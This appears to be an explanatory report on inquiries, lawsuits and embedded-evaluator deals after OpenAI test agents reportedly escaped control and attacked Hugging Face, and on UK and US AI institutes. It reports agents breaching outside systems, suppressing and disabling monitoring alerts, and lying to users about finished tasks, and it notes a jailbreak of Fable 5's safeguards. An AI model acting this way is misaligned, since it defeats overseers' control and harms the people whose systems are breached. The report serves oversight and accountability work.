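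If the 1,300 transcripts averaged just one million tokens each, they would fill about 2.6 million pages at 500 tokens a page. Alabama's instructions call for images of letter-sized pages with searchable text, on a disc or hard drive. The METR and Redwood team needed permission to process up to 400 million tokens a minute on OpenAI's own models, and still struggled. A state that compels the same records will need technical staff and computing power to analyze them, and it may not want to use the company's model.

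Alabama's request for employee names attracted the most attention. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the state asked OpenAI to name every employee who had raised a safety concern about any model test, with no limit on dates. These employees could be the most useful witnesses in the case, since they might know what managers heard before July. But employees who expect to appear on such a list may hesitate to put their next concern in writing. Alabama could have reduced that risk by asking for the complaints first and the names only where it needed them.

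The 15-state coalition has used a weaker instrument. Iowa's attorney general leads the coalition, which includes Alabama, according to Singh in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that it had joined in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. But Wijk and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended for production, while the rest ran on a publicly available model. Whether the model was released matters legally because rules about products may not cover a model that never left the company.

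### The FTC's inquiry

A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating whether AI companies had committed unfair or deceptive acts, and said formal demands might follow, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC sent the demands to OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source, quoted by Axios, who said the FTC is seeking documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and content about privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to take testimony from the companies' top executives.

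The FTC's request for marketing material follows from its authority to enforce consumer protection law, which lets it ask whether a company's public promises about safety matched its conduct. A company that tested its models recklessly but made no such promises would be harder to pursue on that ground. Consumer protection law did not limit what METR and Redwood could investigate, but they had to accept the limit on their subject that OpenAI negotiated.

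The public may learn little from the FTC for a long time. The agency generally has to keep what it collects through these demands confidential, and the results usually become public only if it sues or settles. Rachael Myrow of the public broadcaster KQED notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that FTC investigations can take years. There is also some reason to question the agency's independence from the industry's political backers. Engadget points out that the FTC's chairman sits on a White House AI task force that seems more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulating it.

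Under the plan to send demands to outside organisations, an agency could in principle demand that METR and Redwood hand over their investigators' notes or the private report they gave OpenAI, which contains far more of the agents' reasoning than the public version. This would bypass OpenAI's redactions. It might also persuade companies that anything they show an outside evaluator will end up with a prosecutor. A similar fear influenced the drafting of the report in August.

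### How California obtained its evidence

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office sued the company on 16 November.

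The lawsuit makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, which would breach California's Unfair Competition Law. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. The California Attorney General's Office argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. METR's terms had excluded these questions.

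These are allegations, and as of mid-November no court had ruled on any of them. The state makes them "on information and belief", which means it believes they are true but does not claim first-hand knowledge. Its lawyers also describe the evidence in a way meant to win the case.

The state alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, the figure that has attracted the most notice. The state does not explain, where it gives this number, how OpenAI conveyed it. There are at least three possibilities, so the subpoena may not have produced the alleged admission.

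OpenAI may have supplied the number in response to a subpoena, but California's account of the company's responses makes this doubtful. The state complains that it received only public information, blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and high-level descriptions of selected incidents. It says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

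OpenAI may instead have volunteered the number in a meeting. Myrow reports that a company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, denied that OpenAI had stonewalled and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times. Such briefings are formally voluntary, but a company that has been subpoenaed has a strong reason to offer them.

California also had an existing binding agreement with OpenAI, under which Bonta and other officials cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. Its security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. These details come from *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a post on the trade blog Shopifreaks that summarises a POLITICO report. The post also quotes Bonta as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The agreement may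 have given the state a channel to OpenAI separate from the subpoena.

So the 80 incidents can't yet count as evidence that compulsion works. Much of the other material in the complaint also seems to come from publications. The Associated Press reports that Bonta relied on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report OpenAI published a month later on how models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

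If California's account is right, OpenAI gave three invited researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks, but gave California's attorney general only a few dozen redacted communications in the month and a half after the state announced its subpoena. The most likely explanation is that the researchers and the state were asking about different things. METR and Redwood wanted to understand the agents, had agreed not to examine the company's conduct, and let OpenAI remove secrets before publication. California was considering whether to sue and could use anything OpenAI provided as evidence, so the subpoena gave OpenAI a reason to be careful as well as a reason to comply.

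It is too early to conclude that the subpoena failed. Six or seven weeks is not long in a dispute of this kind, and OpenAI contests the state's description. The lawsuit also lets California use pretrial discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other under a judge's supervision. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed by Myrow, thinks this could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public might not see that account if the parties settle before trial.

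The fines are unlikely to matter much to OpenAI unless the court counts violations broadly. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted another way, such as by the number of people misled. California is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models. An order to change its testing would go further than anything METR, Alabama or the 15 states have been able to impose.

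### The Senate and the Australian Parliament

A US Senate committee can also compel evidence by subpoenaing documents and witnesses. Refusing to comply is a crime that carries up to a year in jail, though in practice the Senate has to refer the case and the Justice Department has to decide to prosecute. Ignoring a letter from an individual senator carries no penalty, so the Senate inquiry into OpenAI has legal force only where a committee backs it with a subpoena.

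The Australian parliamentary hearing concerns a different incident. California alleges that in June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites, and Myrow says one target was a health statistics portal. An Australian parliamentary committee can summon witnesses, and either house can punish contempt with up to six months in prison or, for a company, a fine of up to 25,000 Australian dollars. The fine would be negligible for OpenAI, and Australia would struggle to enforce a summons against an executive who stayed in California.

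Hearings have a different advantage because legislators usually ask their questions in public. If an executive answers evasively, the answer is on the record, and the press and other investigators can check it against documents that emerge later. METR's interviews with OpenAI's researchers were not public. But politicians have only a few minutes each and may not know enough to press a technical witness, so a hearing is better suited to committing a company to an account of events than to reconstructing what 1,200 agents did.

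### Why the incident counts don't compare

The incident counts from these inquiries are not directly comparable. METR documented 44 incidents in its spring assessment of four companies, while California alleges more than 80 at OpenAI alone. These figures do not show that OpenAI had twice as many problems as the four companies together, or that California's investigators found what METR had missed.

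METR counted cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, using what companies chose to share and what was known by the spring. California's count covers occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of agents during testing. An agent that lied to a user about finishing a task might appear only in METR's count. The two counts also cover different periods, and OpenAI spent the months after July searching its records for misbehaviour it had overlooked.

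It is equally unclear what counts as one incident. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", so a break-in by about 700 agents counts once, as presumably does a single agent briefly reaching a website it should not have. International Business Times UK notes that the company reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one in July. California disputes this and cites the Australian breach.

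The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. A company that reviews a year of transcripts will report more incidents than one that waits for victims to contact it. California alleges that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. If regulators treat a high number as proof of bad conduct, they will reward the companies that search least.

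A fair comparison would need the same definition of an incident, the same time period and a similar search at every company. The FTC could require this under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to supply information for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. In 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and gave them 45 days to respond. It could ask every major developer the same questions about loss-of-control incidents, but it would still need someone with access to the transcripts to check the answers.

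## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate a past attack. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised a more lasting arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator later that month. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, but these are much narrower than what its chief executive promised.

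### The September pledges

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that every company developing the most capable models give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* puts it. The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Anthropic committed to this proposal, which it could carry out alone. Amodei's other two proposals needed the agreement of rival companies and foreign governments.

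He said the evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams, and could speak to staff directly, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Reuters quotes his promise that they could publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

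Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom a banking regulator places inside a bank. The evaluators would have desks and badges as those supervisors do, but less authority, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, would choose them and could end the arrangement.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and should agree on scope and access with the company before testing began. A scope agreed in advance suits a test of one particular claim, but it does not fit easily with the open-ended checking that Amodei had described.

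On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Reuters notes that the Accord did not specify how to conduct these reviews. A company could therefore apparently comply by hiring a firm of its choice for a short review, which makes the Accord a much weaker commitment than Altman's. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI had to say which promise it was keeping.

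### Anthropic appoints Faculty

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in mid-September, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. The evaluators were to have employee-like access, but Anthropic said it was still working out what they could see and how they would report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

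Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Companies paying their own auditors is a familiar problem in financial auditing, and researchers have tested what happens when someone else pays.

The stronger objection to Faculty is that reporting Claude to be dangerous could hurt its parent company's sales. The parent, Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025 and promotes Anthropic's tools to large companies. When NPR asked both companies about the possible conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful "if people can trust what they report", which does not answer the objection.

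Accenture's size is an advantage in an evaluator, because it could survive losing Anthropic as a client, whereas a small non-profit that lost access to the leading models would have little left to evaluate. People with the right skills and no ties to the industry are also hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that qualified people will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. But having an old colleague at Anthropic is a weaker conflict of interest than having a current sales partnership with it, and Anthropic could have avoided the partnership by choosing another evaluator.

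### What the evaluators asked for

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI. Reuters and Tom's Guide report four of the conditions:

- Evaluators control their findings.
- They have broad access to the company.
- They have protection from retaliation.
- They have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess.

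Anthropic's choice of Accenture seems to fail the last of these. METR and Redwood admitted in August that the hope of further invitations influenced how they wrote about OpenAI. The demand for protection from retaliation addresses this problem.

The evaluators already had a more detailed standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and a group at Princeton among the forum's founding members, and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits the standard to Conrad Stosz and colleagues. Stosz chairs the forum and is head of governance at Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, is one of the four organisations OpenAI later chose.

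SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, has described how it applies the standard's five conditions.

1. Access and resources. The evaluator tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, and asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. If the access was too limited to judge something, the public report must admit it.
2. Conflicts of interest. Payment can never depend on the results, and no AI developer may control the evaluator's work through its organisation or its money. SecureBio does ask some companies to cover its costs. It discloses this, along with any other conflicts.
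3. Analytic autonomy. The evaluator chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes the report. The developer sees the report early only so that it can point out confidential business information.
4. Transparent methods and results. Readers learn which tests the evaluator ran, with which tools and settings, on which versions of the model and over what period, as well as the results.
5. Sensitive information. The evaluator withholds dangerous technical details and protected intellectual property. The developer cannot use redaction to hide a poor result, and the evaluator says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

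Much of AEF-1 works through disclosure, so an evaluator with poor access can still comply by describing how poor it was. SecureBio did so for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before release, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment to fit. SecureBio disclosed this and cited AEF-1's guidance that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The disclosure let readers discount the result accordingly, but it did not give SecureBio more time to test.

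The open letter is stricter about commercial ties than AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it. SecureBio discloses conflicts other than funding, while the letter would rule out any evaluator with a substantial side business. Faculty could plausibly comply with a disclosure rule, but it would have trouble meeting the letter's standard.

### The October dispute over publication

In early October, the companies and the evaluators were still arguing about who would control the reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past this issue.

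Both companies objected to this account. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published.

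But Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and the two sides built a relationship. A right of approval is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of no editorial control. Anthropic's explanation makes some sense because newcomers are more likely to make technical mistakes, but a right to comment would be enough to catch those. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, the only embedded evaluator it had named by then would be working under terms that give it less independence.

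The companies' main worry was that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, but an employee may not speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague listens. The parties also discussed stopping an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, though it would be a heavy restriction in such a small field. An organisation like METR, which works with both companies, would need a separate team for each.

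Someone with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that, to judge risk, evaluators often need information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property. METR's heavily redacted report on the pace of Anthropic's research is an example. A rule against removing unfavourable findings gives little protection here, because the company can leave a finding in place and remove the evidence for it as a trade secret.

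Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. That was broadly true in October, but the evaluators could still embarrass a company that had publicly promised independence. Anthropic's position appears to have changed within three days, before Reuters published anything about the talks, although a single unnamed source is weak evidence for how or why.

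### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety employees that same month. A spokesperson said the three had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

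Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this, saying it remained committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising the contracts.

The two accounts may describe the same conduct. When an employee tells an evaluator more than company policy permits, the company sees it as mishandling sensitive information, while the employee sees it as helping the evaluator. Which account is fairer depends on what the three disclosed and what OpenAI had authorised them to disclose. Even if OpenAI was within its rights, the dismissals probably made its remaining staff more cautious with evaluators. Staff who fear for their jobs can leave an evaluator with little information, even when its contract grants every permission.

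### The summer pilot

OpenAI had tried an embedded evaluation before either chief executive made a pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside the company to examine its system for monitoring agents. This evaluation was separate from the Hugging Face inquiry, though the dates overlap. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

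OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, although METR had been free to do so in its spring assessment of four companies. METR and Redwood accepted weak publication terms in return for deep access, and said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

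### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI wrote in a post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". It negotiated different terms with each.

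Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its conditions in detail. For the other three, the table below relies mainly on statements by OpenAI and Apollo reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Details of Apollo's access come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and details of Goodfire's and Transluce's access come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. A dash marks an unknown condition.

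| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring, debugging and aligning models during training, by studying their internals | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment would cover monitoring | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception |
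| Models and records | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant code, training data, reasoning traces, test results and monitoring records | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Checkpoints from that run, with records of training, tests and monitoring | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chain of thought; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
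| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Payment | – | – | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace |
| Does OpenAI approve the evaluator's staff? | – | – | – | Yes, after checks on security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
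| Redaction | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports | Some findings as the work proceeds | Its findings | Its own report, covering released models only |

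Goodfire fits the definition of an independent evaluator least well. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

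METR has more freedom, but only for one training run and within the access OpenAI has agreed to. It can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than a proposal METR had published in October. In that proposal, METR said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

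Apollo cannot publish a claim it hears in conversation unless it confirms the claim independently or gets a formal attestation from OpenAI. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that OpenAI trained a model on examples from a safety test, which would make the model's good score meaningless. Apollo might confirm this by finding the examples in the training data. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

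This compromise is sensible because it protects OpenAI from a report based on an employee's mistake and makes a refusal visible. In METR's spring pilot, by contrast, a company could leave without anyone outside knowing. But Apollo can only report a refusal if it knows what to ask about, so it depends on employees being willing to talk.

The agreements improve on earlier practice in other ways too. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are both longer than AEF-1's 20 business days, and much longer than the four days SecureBio had with Astra. Most such contracts are confidential, but Transluce has published its main terms and will document its working conditions using AEF-1. It will also publish a list of the further access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, though OpenAI still decides each request.

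### What Transluce can publish about an internal model

A hypothetical case illustrates the restriction on internal-only models. Suppose Transluce examines a model that OpenAI uses only internally and finds that it deceives its users in a way OpenAI's tests miss. Six weeks might well be long enough to discover this, because Transluce can read the model's raw chain of thought.

Transluce could not publish a finding that a model in use at OpenAI was deceiving people, because its agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, even if it removes the technical details. It could publish how OpenAI's tests performed on released models and say whether OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions.

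OpenAI would see the report before publication so that it could request redactions. The unredacted findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to that committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve them. The committee is a useful reader because it is independent of the managers who run the tests. But it belongs to the organisation under assessment, and Transluce names no regulator or other outsider who would receive the full version. Transluce also does not say whether it could publish the finding if OpenAI later released the model.

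The restriction covers some of the riskiest models. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, and METR and Redwood could describe their behaviour because OpenAI had no right to redact the whole subject. Under Transluce's terms, most of their report would have stayed private. If OpenAI is worried that results on unreleased models would reveal its upcoming launches to competitors, it could already remove the details that identify the model.

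### The argument over employee-level access

Critics said almost at once that OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. Transluce agrees about its own pilot, and wrote in its announcement that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The terms for METR and Apollo, two of the other three evaluators, don't indicate that they got something quite different.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to OpenAI employees. She also said that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

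These limits affect some questions much more than others. Apollo can look for signs of subversion in checkpoints and reasoning traces without reading anyone's messages. But an evaluator studying whether OpenAI ignored warnings before the July attack, a question in California's lawsuit, would want the messages more than the model. Von Arx also values conversations because employees can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked. An evaluator that speaks only to people the company picked is less likely to hear about a problem the company wants to avoid.

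Korbak made a related complaint after the announcement, saying embedded auditing would work only if auditors got employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He also called Altman's September promise an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. He has a personal dispute with the company, but the published terms support his first point, since they give all four organisations a specific job.

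Apollo has argued for more access than it received. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo believes a truly independent assessment requires all the relevant data, logs and documents, even when the developer is trying to hide something unfavourable. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, says, for example, that if a model scores well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, an evaluator needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained it to pass that test. Apollo's pilot includes relevant training data, but OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and Apollo may struggle to tell whether a particular refusal was justified.

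OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen those most important for testing key safety claims. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

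Raila has a point about the lack of a standard, since AEF-1 covers independent evaluations in general and the evaluators' open letter had been public for only about two months. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its own chief executive had promised. Concern about trade secrets explains more of it. A company's Slack contains a great deal that is useful to a competitor but not to a safety evaluator, and few companies would open it to outsiders without some limit. That concern is a much less convincing reason to control which employees may approach Apollo. OpenAI can already remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, so a private conversation would not by itself make a secret public. Apollo could still pass the secret to a rival, but it could do the same with the code and training data that OpenAI has agreed to show it.

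Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but should also say clearly that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning the September pledge. The agreements are generous by the Accord's standard, because OpenAI has allowed four outside organisations into its offices or systems and the Accord called only for an auditor or evaluator.

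Mowshowitz hopes the pilots will lead to the fuller access Altman described. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 with "broader and deeper embedded access", but they have not settled the details.

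## Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States

Besides the private evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, Britain and the United States have public bodies that test models: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and an American centre best known as CAISI. Both are taxpayer-funded and can use secret government information, but neither can legally compel a company to hand over a model.

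### Two small public bodies

Britain's AISI dates from November 2023. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, set up the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024 (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and by November the centre had a third name, abbreviated CAISSI.

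Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year federal loan to reach about $15 million for 2026, and puts AISI's budget at almost six times that. These figures imply that AISI spends $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, so CAISI probably has about 30.

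| | AISI | CAISI, now CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A government decision; no regulatory powers | A departmental decision; Congress has not written its duties into law |
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, when it took its present name in February 2025 | NIST, within the Commerce Department |
| Head | Henry de Zoete | NIST's head, in an acting role |
| Agreements | Voluntary arrangements with the major developers | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |
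| Whom can it make answer? | Nobody | Nobody |
| What does it publish? | Research and test results | No model assessments since June 2026 |

### How a pre-release test works

A voluntary test usually goes through five steps.

1. The company and the institute sign a standing agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the American institute in August 2024, which Jackson describes as not legally binding.
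2. They settle on a model. AISI concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones.
3. The company provides access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none.
4. The institute runs quick tests, then slower ones if the results are worrying. In AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, automated tests take one to two weeks including the report. Manual work by specialists takes another one to two weeks. Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with a study of how much the model helps real people, takes several weeks.
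5. The institute sends its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. The company then decides whether to release the model.

If the three kinds of testing ran one after another, they would take at least five weeks, counting "several" as three. A company that delivers its model two weeks before launch leaves time for little more than the automated tests, and AISI warns against drawing strong claims from those alone. These timings are an ideal from AISI's early days, and it has probably become faster since. In April 2026 it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model.

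A company can also limit access by withholding the version of its model that has no safeguards. The institute can only respond by saying so in its report, if it is free to publish one.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete told the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access. Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI both launched further models. Unnamed sources told Politico that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the companies not to share these with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official, also unnamed, said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy can't always have prevented AISI from testing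 a model before its public release, because AISI had done so with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

AISI could not order either company to provide access or fine it for withholding access. An evaluator left out of a launch can often test the public version afterwards, but Mythos 5.1 had no public version. AISI regained access through diplomacy. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House changed its mind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By then Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks.

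### What public status adds

A government evaluator can learn things about attackers that a private one cannot. To test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, an evaluator needs to know who might try and where they would get stuck. AISI says that this work often requires highly sensitive information about particular groups and methods. Without it, a tester may be unable to tell whether a chatbot's long, alarming answer would remove a real obstacle.

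NIST's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government can take part. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Through these links, officials can also act on a finding before it becomes public, for example by repairing a vulnerable system.

A security clearance gives an evaluator access to the government's files but not the company's. NIST's description of its agreements covers models, research and the exchange of information, but mentions no right to interview staff or read internal records. Without a statute, neither institute can demand interviews or records, or delay a release. A cleared official has no more authority than a METR researcher to investigate whether managers ignored a warning.

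### The White House and model vetting

Other parts of the US government do have legal powers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after Anthropic launched them. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models for everyone, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). It traced the government's concern to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions within weeks, though Mythos 5 went only to American organisations the government had approved.

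CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the ban, but Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government had the power to take a model off the market and the staff to examine it, but the examination seems to have had little effect on the decision.

The ban also makes the agreements look less voluntary. A company that refuses to cooperate with CAISI breaks no law, but it may reasonably worry about how another agency will respond. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. Such pressure may secure cooperation, but companies have no published standard to consult about what the government requires or to cite if officials treat them unfairly.

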